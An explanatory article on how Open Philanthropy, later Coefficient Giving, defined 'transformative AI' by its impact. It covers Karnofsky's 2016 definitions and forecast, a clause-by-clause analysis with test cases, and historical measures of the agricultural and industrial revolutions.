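# Transformative AI defined by impact comparable to the industrial revolution

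## How Open Philanthropy came to define transformative AI by its impact

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition in civilization "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Holden Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization he co-founded and led, needed a name for the developments in AI it most wanted to prepare for. An AI system qualifies by the size of its effect on the world, regardless of how it works or whether it resembles a human mind. Forecasters and other funders have since adopted the term, and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, still organizes much of its AI work around it.

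### How the funder chose its causes

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By November 2025, when it changed its name, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

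Donors mostly give to fields they already care about, as Coefficient Giving (2025) observed when it announced its new name. The organization instead tries to compare causes before committing money to any of them, using three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money a cause already attracts, since an extra dollar tends to go further where others give little. Tractability is how much additional progress philanthropic funding can bring about.

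Open Philanthropy combined these criteria with a willingness to fund work that had a low chance of success, an approach it called hits-based giving. EA Funds, which started its own Transformative AI Fund in 2026, explains that most early-stage grants return little or nothing, and an occasional huge success makes up for the rest. Such a funder has reason to look closely at extreme outcomes, including unlikely ones.

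Open Philanthropy first described advanced AI by its potential capabilities. Its short 2015 investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discussed algorithms that could efficiently perform many or even all human cognitive tasks. Open Philanthropy introduced the impact-based definition a year later.

### The reasoning of May 2016

Karnofsky started from importance, meaning how many people a cause affects and how deeply. Under hits-based giving, the question became how large the highest imaginable impact would be. For causes in US policy, Open Philanthropy had measured this in money, and the biggest policy changes it had discussed might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought that some causes called for a larger scale, and for these he proposed asking whether a development in the cause could compare with the most significant developments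 in history. He expected the answer to be "no" for most causes, including most of those Open Philanthropy worked on.

He was thinking of the agricultural revolution (the shift to farming that began roughly 10,000 years ago) and the industrial revolution. He believed that both had fundamentally and permanently changed the nature of civilization. He offered no measurements to support the choice, which rested on his own judgment about history. That judgment was not eccentric, but a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, published charts to support it only in 2019.

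Karnofsky saw two ways AI might have an impact comparable to that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AI systems could become broad enough in their abilities to outperform people in a wide array of jobs, which would transform the economy, possibly fast. Or they could make major contributions to science and engineering, perhaps in a single field, and so speed up the arrival of some other transformative technology. He added that new technologies and ideas seem to have driven both earlier revolutions, and that people had produced them by applying their intelligence. If machines could do that kind of work, another revolution could come about in the same way.

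Karnofsky also used the two revolutions to answer the objection that such dramatic change was impossible. Two such events had occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and each had sped up innovation, which arguably made another transition more likely. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often such transitions occur, but they show that they are possible, and he needed little more than that to justify investigating further.

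### Why the existing terms did not serve

Writers already had terms for the advanced AI they expected, each defined by what the AI could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every domain of interest. Karnofsky, following Wikipedia, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence is an AI system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

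Karnofsky thought that a system fitting any of these descriptions would probably be transformative. But he could also imagine transformative AI that fit none of them. For example, AI systems might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, yet still be bad at many other things people do.

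Karnofsky gave two reasons for wanting a term that included such systems. First, their benefits and risks might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention, so an organization that watched only for human-like machines could miss equally large effects. Second, his view of how soon transformative AI might arrive depended on there being many possible paths to it, some of which would not require replicating most of what a human brain does. The wording also let him set aside disputes that have little bearing on impact, such as whether machines could be conscious.

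The breadth of the term affects any forecast that uses it. If AGI would almost certainly be transformative, and some narrower systems would be too, then transformative AI is at least about as likely as AGI by any given year. A reader who thinks AGI is improbable in the near term can consistently give transformative AI a higher probability.

### The first forecast

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He considered this moderately robust, meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. Because the one-sentence definition leaves so much to judgment, he based the forecast on a second, more detailed definition that lists the kinds of AI that would qualify. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that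 meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

Karnofsky found little help in the published evidence. He considered a 2014 survey the most useful. In it, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Both dates fall inside the 20-year window, and high-level machine intelligence is for the most part a more demanding target than transformative AI. But Karnofsky distrusted the survey because he suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts, and that people who agree to answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology. Respondents might also have erred in the other direction, by extrapolating from past progress and overlooking the money and researchers then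 pouring into the field. The best trend to consider was the date at which affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain, but that date might already have passed, and it was a poor guide to what AI systems would be able to do.

Karnofsky therefore relied mostly on private conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were early-career machine learning researchers and close friends of his, whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) With three other young researchers, they were compiling a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine.

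The list was relevant to a question that Karnofsky considered open, which was whether AI advances through a very large number of specialized insights or whether a few general methods can advance it across many tasks at once. Recent results from deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, supported the second answer. In a standard image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010, before the contestants adopted deep learning, to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The same general approach was producing results in speech recognition and the game of Go. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs of similar breadth would be enough.

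A long and varied list of open problems would have lowered his estimate. He thought the list was not clearly long, many of the problems might share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. He acknowledged that the group could have missed many problems. Taken together, the personal estimates of the people compiling the list came to 10% or more.

Karnofsky wrote that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood and that the attempt might be entirely futile. He acknowledged that his advisers were junior and did not represent the field. The list of problems was unpublished, and his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations", so he did not expect to convince many readers. The only ways he could suggest for an outsider to reach the same view were to build equally trusting relationships with technical advisers or to become an expert.

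In the 2016 companion post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with the 2015 investigation, Karnofsky also worried that he was in an echo chamber of advisers and effective altruists. To try to correct for this, Open Philanthropy had sought out skeptics, requesting 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle and holding 25 by the time of the post. It met fewer strong skeptics than it had expected, but this result is less reassuring because a few prominent researchers it suspected were highly skeptical declined to talk.

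The 10% figure is a fair record of what a small, well-informed group believed in 2016, but it gives other people little independent evidence because they cannot inspect what went into it. It could still be good enough for a hits-based funder, since Open Philanthropy had already begun making AI grants in 2015 and was deciding how high a priority to give the field. Karnofsky thought AI would probably have been a focus area even without the forecast, though a lower priority.

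### What the definition was for

In the companion post, Karnofsky assessed AI against the three criteria, using the new term to set the scope of the subject. He argued that most of AI's importance as a cause came from the possibility of transformative AI. Driverless cars, cheaper surveillance and the automation of jobs also interested Open Philanthropy, but as secondary concerns. On neglectedness, he saw a large field building AI and very little work on reducing its risks. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that the methods behind AI would change so much before transformative AI arrived that safety research done in 2016 would be irrelevant. A real chance of arrival within 20 years weakened that argument, so the forecast supported the case for tractability as well as importance.

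The boundary led Open Philanthropy to commit more senior staff time to AI that year than to its other focus areas, and to concentrate on two dangers of transformative AI: deliberate misuse, and accidents in which a capable system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It gave less priority to unemployment and inequality, which Karnofsky expected to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

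By late 2020 the definition also guided grants for AI policy. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser listed 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, including grants to OpenAI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy judged projects by whether they might improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI. Recipients did not have to care about transformative AI themselves, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that relatively few people in AI governance shared the focus. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, made the definition an eligibility rule. The funder wanted projects that addressed impacts on the scale of transformative AI and excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks.

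### Later official wordings

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, repeated the 2016 sentence and reported that most newcomers misunderstood it. He blamed popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show how large the original industrial revolution was, he used charts of human well-being across recorded history. He kept the forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but clarified that the full impact need not arrive by 2036, as long as developments in AI had by then made it more or less inevitable.

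In his 2020 piece on governance, Muehlhauser adopted his colleague Ajeya Cotra's shorter definition of transformative AI as software with at least "as profound an impact on the world's trajectory" as the industrial revolution had. This version drops the agricultural revolution and replaces "comparable to" with a minimum. A transition somewhat smaller than the industrial revolution therefore no longer qualifies, though it might have under the 2016 definition.

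When it introduced a 2024 guide to its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy again described transformative AI partly by ability, as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilization. That description would exclude the narrow but world-changing systems that Karnofsky had deliberately included. It was not an official definition, however, since Open Philanthropy stated in the guide that it had no "institutional view" on AI.

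The fullest wording in current use is closer to the original because it again names both the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* refers to progress that leads to changes in civilization "at least as large as" those of the two revolutions, which keeps the minimum from 2020. Open Philanthropy had published the same sentence before it changed its name.

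The organization used the term more loosely elsewhere in 2026. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, from May, a member of its AI program described scenarios in which machines do practically everything humans can, only faster and better, and decades of scientific progress happen in months or years. In its June *Request for Proposals* on global health, Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on a world transformed by AI and sought projects about outcomes that are "discontinuous" but not catastrophic. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which invited founders in September to start new AI safety projects, opened with a warning that the world is not ready for transformative AI but did not define the term.

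## The two definitions of 2016, clause by clause

Karnofsky's post of May 2016 defines transformative AI in two ways. Under the conceptual definition, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Later documents mostly repeat this one-sentence definition, as Karnofsky did in his companion post. He based his forecast on the longer, detailed definition. Because of differences in a few words, a system can satisfy one definition and fail the other.

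### The conceptual definition

"Precipitates" is the hardest word, because it determines how much of the transition AI has to cause. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines precipitating something as making it happen suddenly or "sooner than it should". For example, a resignation can precipitate a leadership crisis in a party that was already falling apart. In this sense, AI could merely trigger the transition, or hasten one that was coming anyway.

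Scholars of war and revolution have used the word more technically, and not always in the same way. The political scientist Harry Eckstein, in *On the Etiology of Internal Wars* (1965), distinguished the precipitants of wars within a state from their preconditions, and argued that research should concentrate on the latter. Lawrence Stone, in a classic history of the English Civil War that Routledge reissued in 2017, divided the causes into preconditions from 1529 to 1629, precipitants from 1629 to 1639, and triggers from 1640 to 1642. A precipitant in Stone's sense operates over years and still needs a trigger to set off the war. The historian Tim Harris writes that if pressed for the literal cause of the same war, he would name Charles I's decision to raise his standard at Nottingham in August 1642. He adds that this hardly helps, because it doesn't explain why the king made that choice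 or why the situation was so volatile by then.

Karnofsky did not specify what kind of cause AI has to be. He almost certainly did not mean the sole cause, since he allowed for human scientists working alongside AI and thought that new technologies and ideas had only "largely" driven the two earlier revolutions. But the definition would be too broad if it covered any AI that triggered such a transition. If a crude early-warning program mistook a flock of birds for missiles and started a nuclear war that ended industrial civilization, AI would have precipitated a transition of the required size, yet few people would call that program transformative AI.

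The most natural reading of "precipitate" is that AI must be the main cause, though this is inferred from the detailed definition nearby, which twice uses the phrase "most significant driver". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four published definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and still found it unclear what it would mean for AI to precipitate change comparable to the industrial revolution.

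On any of these readings, AI that could cause a transition but never does has not precipitated one. This distinction is easy to lose in paraphrase. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, whose revision history includes edits by Leo (2022), changed from covering technology with the "potential to precipitate" a major transition to covering developments at least as significant as the two revolutions. Karnofsky himself wavers a few lines after the definitions, where he remarks that transformative systems need only have "sufficient ability to bring about major changes in the world", which is a weaker condition than bringing the changes about.

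"Transition" is a vaguer word, but Karnofsky saw both revolutions as permanent changes, so a boom followed by a return to normal would not qualify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make a similar point by citing the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the industrial revolution a "phase transition" after which the old parameters no longer hold. A transition need not be an improvement either, since Karnofsky's list of other developments that might be transformative in principle included pandemics and the worst cases of climate change.

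The transition also need not be fast. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, attributes to Karnofsky a definition in which the transition occurs "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier ones. His 2016 wording has no such condition. Karnofsky thought AI might transform the economy quickly, but under his definition a change that took 150 years would still count if it were large enough.

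If the transition is slow, it is unclear when AI has precipitated it. Muehlhauser suggested in 2019 that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. By analogy, AI could qualify as transformative once its eventual impact was more or less settled, long before anyone could measure that impact. This reading of "precipitates" is generous but reasonable, since whatever precipitates an event comes before most of the event's effects.

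"Comparable to (or more significant than)" sets no upper limit and only a vague lower one. It does not specify whether to compare incomes, populations, health or political power. Because the sentence names the agricultural *or* industrial revolution, AI needs to match only one of them. In 2019, Muehlhauser described the required transition as "at least as large in magnitude" as the industrial revolution, before the shorter wording of 2020 turned "comparable" into a minimum.

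### The detailed definition

Karnofsky's longer definition consists of three descriptions, and AI that fits any one of them is transformative:

- The research description covers AI systems capable of doing everything human scientists would have to do, "unaided by humans", to develop another technology. That technology must be one that "ultimately becomes widely credited with being the most significant driver" of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
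- The labor description covers AI systems capable of performing, unaided, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or over 50% of total world wages". They must do so at a cost in the same range as employing people.
- The AI-centric description covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology built around AI, once it is advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition.

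The labor description tests only ability. A system could meet it without anyone using the system, any worker losing a job or the economy growing. The description therefore fits awkwardly with a term that people usually explain as being about effects rather than abilities. In the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI*, for example, plex, Yaakov T and Worley state that AGI refers to specific capabilities while transformative AI refers to effects on humanity's well-being. They then quote the detailed definition, including the labor description, which mentions no effects.

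Tying the test to the jobs of 2016 keeps the standard fixed. If AI took over half of all jobs and people moved into new ones, a test based on current jobs would keep changing, and AI might never pass it however much work it did. An evaluator can in principle go through the work of 2016 and check how much of it AI can do.

The "and/or" joins two very different targets. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, reported in *Just 10 percent of workers receive nearly half of global pay* (2019) that the best-paid tenth of workers received 48.9% of world pay and the lower half received 6.4%. An AI system that could do the work of the best-paid tenth, and a little more, would therefore pass on wages. Another could pass on jobs by doing the work of slightly more than the lower half, which earns a small fraction of world pay. UN News' *Pay packet inequality growing worldwide,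 says new UN report* puts almost half of the world's workers, about 1.6 billion people, at just $200 a month. Much of their work is presumably manual, so that system would need capable robots, while the one that passed on wages might need few. (These figures count workers, not full-time jobs, so they only roughly match Karnofsky's categories.)

"Total world wages" is also ambiguous, because it could include or exclude the earnings of the self-employed. The 2019 figures include them. In a later release, *Is wage inequality decreasing globally?*, the ILO estimated that the best-paid tenth receive nearly 38% of the global wage bill, and noted that one worker in three does not earn a wage. If only wages count, an AI system would have to cover considerably more than the best-paid tenth to reach 50%.

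The description is also hard to apply because it is about tasks, whereas people hold jobs. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) describes jobs as collections of complementary tasks and uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Jones thinks that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its wages. Karnofsky's wording allows an evaluator to count either tasks or whole jobs. An AI system that could do three quarters of the tasks in every job, but no job completely, would easily pass if the evaluator counted tasks and would fail if it had to do all the tasks in more than half of jobs.

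The condition on cost excludes systems that are impressive but too expensive to compete with people. In a footnote to the post on its website, Open Philanthropy identifies cost as the reason a superintelligence, an AGI or a high-level machine intelligence might fail the detailed definition. Karnofsky considered the discrepancy minor because the cost of computing has generally fallen quickly.

The AI-centric description tests only a system's effect. It sets no level of ability, so a narrow system would qualify if it drove a large enough transition, while a highly capable one that changed little would not. An evaluator has to establish that a large enough transition has occurred, or is at least well under way, and then rank its causes. Karnofsky gave a dramatic leap in surveillance as an example, but wrote that whether it counted would depend on how it played out. There is a separate dispute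 over whether the definition should include political and military change of this kind.

The research description combines ability and effect. The AI must be capable of all the scientific work, and the resulting technology must actually become known as the main driver of a transition. An evaluator could test the ability as soon as the system was finished, but the technology might not become known as the main driver for decades. Until then, nobody can be sure that a given system fits the description, even if it can do everything a scientist does.

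"Widely credited" also makes the outcome depend on opinion. The AI-centric description requires a technology to be the most significant driver, but this phrase requires people to believe that it was. They could be wrong, or still disagree centuries later, as historians do about the causes of the English Civil War.

Karnofsky said he included "unaided" to draw a clear line between these systems and the AI of 2016. He did not expect the research to happen without people, who might make faster progress with AI than AI would alone. Human help therefore does not disqualify a system that could have managed without it. But if human scientists developed a technology that transformed the world, and an AI system that took no part could have done all the work, that system would also literally fit the description. Karnofsky surely did not intend this, but only the conceptual definition, which requires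 AI to cause the transition, clearly rules it out.

### Why neither definition implies the other

Karnofsky wrote that neither definition "strictly implies the other", although he thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the conceptual one. The labor description is the main reason this is quite likely rather than certain. AI that could do most of the world's paid work might go unused, or people might use it widely and get a smaller change than they expected.

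Jones's work suggests how the smaller change could come about. In one illustrative calculation, reported by the blog Conversable Economist in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up 50% of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. Economists count capital among the inputs, so cognitive labor in this example must earn well over half of all pay. If the world economy looked like that, an AI that could do all of this work at human cost would satisfy the labor description. But a 19% gain is far smaller than that of an industrial revolution, since an economy growing at 2% a year, roughly the long-run American average per person, gains as much in about nine years.

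The gain is small because of what Jones calls weak links, tasks that limit the whole economy if nobody can do them faster or better. He considers it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but only once it has automated the vast majority of these tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Growth accelerates over the following 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

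Many AI researchers and heads of AI companies expect much larger effects within decades or even years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Whichever side is right, the labor description does not imply the conceptual definition as long as an economy could contain AI with these abilities and still grow at an ordinary pace.

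Karnofsky expected AI with such broad abilities to far surpass people in some fields, and so probably to meet one of the other descriptions as well. This prediction is plausible and supports his "quite likely", but it does not follow from the wording.

The implication also fails in the other direction, as one of Karnofsky's examples shows. His AI that reads papers, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments would speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, but he did not say that it works unaided. If people still had to carry out the experiments, it would not perform all the functions of human scientists, so it would not fit the research description. The detailed definition would then exclude a system that the conceptual definition includes, unless the system fitted one of the other descriptions. The word Karnofsky added to distinguish transformative AI from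 the AI of 2016 therefore also excludes some of the narrow, world-changing systems he coined the term for.

### Three test cases

The two definitions give different results for an AI system that could do just over half of the paid work of 2016, at about the cost of human workers, but whose use every government forbids. Under the detailed definition it is transformative AI, because the labor description depends only on what a system can do. If such a system existed by 2036, Karnofsky's forecast would come true even if daily life had not changed. Under the conceptual definition it is not transformative, because it has precipitated no transition. Karnofsky does mention "sufficient ability", which the system arguably has, but the phrase occurs in a passage about which human traits AI can lack, so it seems too weak a basis for dropping the requirement that a transition occur.

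The answer is less clear if the ban might not last. By Muehlhauser's standard, AI can count as transformative before its impact arrives, if that impact is more or less locked in. An evaluator would then have to predict whether governments would keep the ban, a political question that neither definition helps to answer.

Suppose an AI system finds the decisive step toward extremely cheap, clean energy, which is on Karnofsky's list of potentially transformative developments. People choose the problem, correct the system's mistakes and run the experiments, and the new energy source then transforms civilization. Under the detailed definition, the system qualifies, despite the help it received, if it could have done the scientists' part alone and people credit the energy source with the transition. If it could not have done that part alone, it fails the research description. It also fails the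 AI-centric description, because a power plant is not AI-centric technology. Nor would a specialist system of this kind come close to doing half of the world's work.

The conceptual definition does not require independence, so the same system might still qualify. A sensible test is to estimate when people would have found the energy source without AI. If they would have needed another century, it is fair to say that AI precipitated the transition. If a rival team was six months behind, AI only moved the date slightly, which fits the dictionary's "sooner than it should" but hardly makes AI the main cause. The answer changes somewhere between six months and a century, but Karnofsky's sentence does not give a cutoff.

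The last case is a transition caused equally by AI, cheap energy, advances in biology, new manufacturing methods and a geopolitical realignment. The AI-centric description excludes AI, because a cause that ties with four others is not *the* most significant driver. The research description would require that AI could have developed one of the other technologies unaided, and even then that technology would be in the same tie. Only the labor description could still apply, because it does not depend on what caused the transition. The conceptual definition is ambiguous in this case. AI does not qualify if "precipitates" means being the main cause, but it might if the word includes setting off a transition that other causes sustain.

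The strict phrase in the detailed definition has strange consequences. If responsibility could sensibly be divided into percentages, AI responsible for 34% of a transition would not qualify if another technology was responsible for 35%, while AI responsible for 10% would qualify if every other cause had less. Elsewhere in the post, Karnofsky used a looser standard. When he gave competitive stem-cell meat at most a 5% chance, he excluded cases in which AI was "a primary driver" of the development, and a development can have several primary drivers. If the detailed definition had used that phrase, AI in the five-cause case would probably have qualified.

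Even the looser phrase would require deciding what counts as one cause. A historian could lower AI's rank by treating energy and manufacturing as a single industrial advance, or raise it by dividing biology into medicine and agriculture. The causes might also depend on one another. Karnofsky thought that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could speed up almost any of the other developments he listed, perhaps several at once. Part of their contribution would then belong to AI. And if removing any one of the five causes would have prevented the transition, there would be no separate shares to compare.

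The industrial revolution has the same problem, because a historian who applied Karnofsky's strict phrase to it would have to decide whether steam power was its most significant driver or one of several. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone associate its early stages with coal, steam power, factories and railroads, and they use the term for both the introduction of steam and coal and the broader change in society. They observe that electricity and the internal combustion engine, despite their effects, did not by themselves change the nature of civilization as fundamentally as the agricultural revolution did.

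## What the agricultural and industrial revolutions measure

Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify which effects of the two revolutions AI would have to match. The industrial revolution multiplied world production, made it grow faster than before, and moved most people in the countries it reached from farms to cities. AI could match one of these effects and fall far short of another, so how much it would have to change the world depends on which effect is measured.

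### Muehlhauser's six measures

The fullest attempt to measure the industrial revolution's effects was a personal project by one of Karnofsky's colleagues. In 2017 Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, listed the parts of human well-being that seemed most fundamental to him and looked for a measure of each that went back to 1000 BCE. He found nothing usable for happiness or for social ties, because researchers began measuring them only recently. For the rest he settled on six measures:

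- Life expectancy at birth. For the centuries before modern data he drew a slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years, which seemed to be the view of historians.
- GDP per person, where GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. He took the figures from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998).
- The share of people in extreme poverty, meaning on less than a dollar a day. Estimates begin in 1820, and he assumed that nearly everyone was that poor before then.
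- Energy captured per person per day, including food, fuel and raw materials, as estimated by the historian Ian Morris.
- War-making capacity, which Morris scored by comparing the destructive power of armies across history.
- The share of people living in a democracy. The dataset starts in 1800, and he entered zero for every earlier year.

Muehlhauser used war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, though it is an odd measure of well-being. The two are linked because a country whose aircraft can bomb a distant continent within a day can also carry passengers and cargo that fast. Morris gave the West 250 points for war-making capacity in 2000 and every army before 1600 less than 0.2. His two measures cover only the most developed regions of East and West, so energy use probably rose less steeply in the world as a whole.

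All six curves turn sharply upward shortly after 1800. Life expectancy had perhaps varied by 5 years over the preceding millennia, but by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. Average income, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries, stayed between about $90 and $200 a year until 1800 and reached $6,539 in 2000.

The change around 1800 looks sharp partly because Muehlhauser had little or no earlier data on life expectancy, poverty and democracy, and drew those lines nearly flat. This hardly affects the size of the change, though. All the estimates he found for regional life expectancy in the ancient and medieval world were below 45, and often much lower.

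The income curve has a more serious problem, which is that it depends heavily on an adjustment for new goods. De Long estimated that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and published the figures both with and without it. Muehlhauser used the adjusted figures, in which average income rose about 34-fold between 1800 and 2000. Without the adjustment, it rose about 8.5-fold. A forecaster who wanted AI to match the industrial revolution on income would therefore have two targets that differ by a factor of four.

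Two of the measures also have a ceiling. Once most people have escaped extreme poverty, no later event can lift as large a share of humanity out of it, and the spread of democracy is limited in the same way. AI could match the industrial revolution on these measures only by reversing its gains. Muehlhauser did count a catastrophe that returned human well-being to its level before 1760 as transformative.

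Muehlhauser then compared the bend with other famous events. By his rough estimates, the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's people between 1345 and 1353, World War II 2.9% and World War I 0.8%. None of them had a lasting effect on the six curves, or even on world population. One argument is that the plague led to the Renaissance, which led to the Scientific Revolution and then the industrial revolution. He considered this too speculative, but if it is right, the Black Death precipitated a transition of the required size more than four centuries later. He gave a universal cure for cancer as an example of a benefit that would fall short, since it would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy.

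In 2019, Open Philanthropy used these curves to distinguish transformative AI from a "4th industrial revolution". That name implies three earlier revolutions, usually listed as steam and coal, electricity and mass production, and computers. Open Philanthropy judged the change after the first to be much larger than the change after the later two, and larger than the change after the Scientific Revolution. On that view, AI with about as much impact as computers have had would not be transformative.

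The three industrial revolutions overlap, which makes the comparison less clean than the charts suggest. In De Long's adjusted series, average income rose by about half between 1800 and 1850 and then nearly 22-fold by 2000. Almost all of the gain attributed to the first industrial revolution in the charts therefore came while the second and third were under way. Muehlhauser reasonably explained the delay by the time industry took to spread beyond Britain and to improve ordinary people's lives, but he also wrote that treating the industrial revolution as the main cause of the bend was "quite plausibly wrong". Counting the gains from electricity separately would shift some of the first revolution's measured impact to the second. Anyone who uses the charts as a yardstick for AI has to decide whether to include the gains from later technologies that build on it.

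### The long-run growth record

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses a longer series that covers only production. The series tracks gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at about $74 trillion.

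Growth also sped up. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in Roodman's data first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At these rates, the world economy doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years respectively. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred.

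Roodman found that a simple formula fits this history well. In comments on Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he described the growth rate as roughly proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so a tenfold rise in output raises the growth rate about 3.5-fold. The formula cannot hold forever, since it implies infinite output around 2047, but on a graph scaled to fit it, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle ripples on a long-term climb".

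Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the industrial revolution, so it matters whether the revolution was a break in the growth trend or part of a smooth acceleration. If growth had been accelerating smoothly all along, the size of the revolution would depend mostly on the dates a historian chose for it. If there was a break, its size can be measured without relying on that choice.

To find out, Roodman added random shocks to the formula, fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated many possible futures from there. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, each time fitting the formula to all the earlier data, and output was again above the 90th percentile. He concluded that the 19th century broke with the past. A cruder check in AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*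 (2020) put the industrial revolution almost perfectly on trend, but AI Impacts stressed that it had not investigated the question. Roodman's test is the better evidence. He later allowed that growth may be best seen as a series of episodes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky still considered smooth acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

None of this can be more reliable than the early data, which are very poor. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, one by De Long and one begun by the economist Angus Maddison. For the years before 1500, Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their own early figures that they "haven't just pulled numbers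 out of the sky. Well, not often." De Long found that nearly all long-run population estimates agree, but warned that this does not mean they are correct.

Early incomes are even less certain than early populations. De Long noticed that between 1820 and World War II, world population grew faster when average income was higher. He assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and used population growth to estimate income. The changes in medieval income in his table therefore reflect guesses about population growth. Even the 20th-century record is partly reconstructed. According to Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003), only 10 countries had official estimates of national income before World War II. The standard current series, in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025), uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward and extends them backward with growth rates from two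 Maddison databases.

The broad shape is probably right despite these problems. Farmers in 1700 could not have produced anything close to modern output, and an economy that doubled every 23 years could not have done so for long without becoming visibly huge. But a claim that growth rose by a particular factor in a particular century before 1800 deserves little confidence.

### What historians mean by the industrial revolution

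Economic historians disagree about how much Britain's growth rose between about 1760 and 1840, even though this is the best documented part of the industrial revolution. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's estimates from the 1960s, which were long standard, put British output growth at about 3% a year in the first three decades of the 19th century. Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley lowered this to about 2%, and also lowered the estimates for growth before 1800. They gave less weight to cotton, which grew very fast but started as a small part of the economy. In *Thoughts On The Industrial Revolution*, a response to essays by Crafts, Harley and others, Goldstone wrote that he was "mightily impressed" by the efforts to measure British industry more precisely.

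On the lower figures, the British industrial revolution raised growth by little more than one percentage point over two generations. Muehlhauser quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who similarly wrote that efficiency growth in successful economies went from close to zero to close to 1% a year. At 1% a year, efficiency multiplies more than sevenfold in two centuries. The industrial revolution's impact was so large mainly because the faster growth lasted so long. To match that impact within 20 years, AI would have to raise growth far more than the industrial revolution did.

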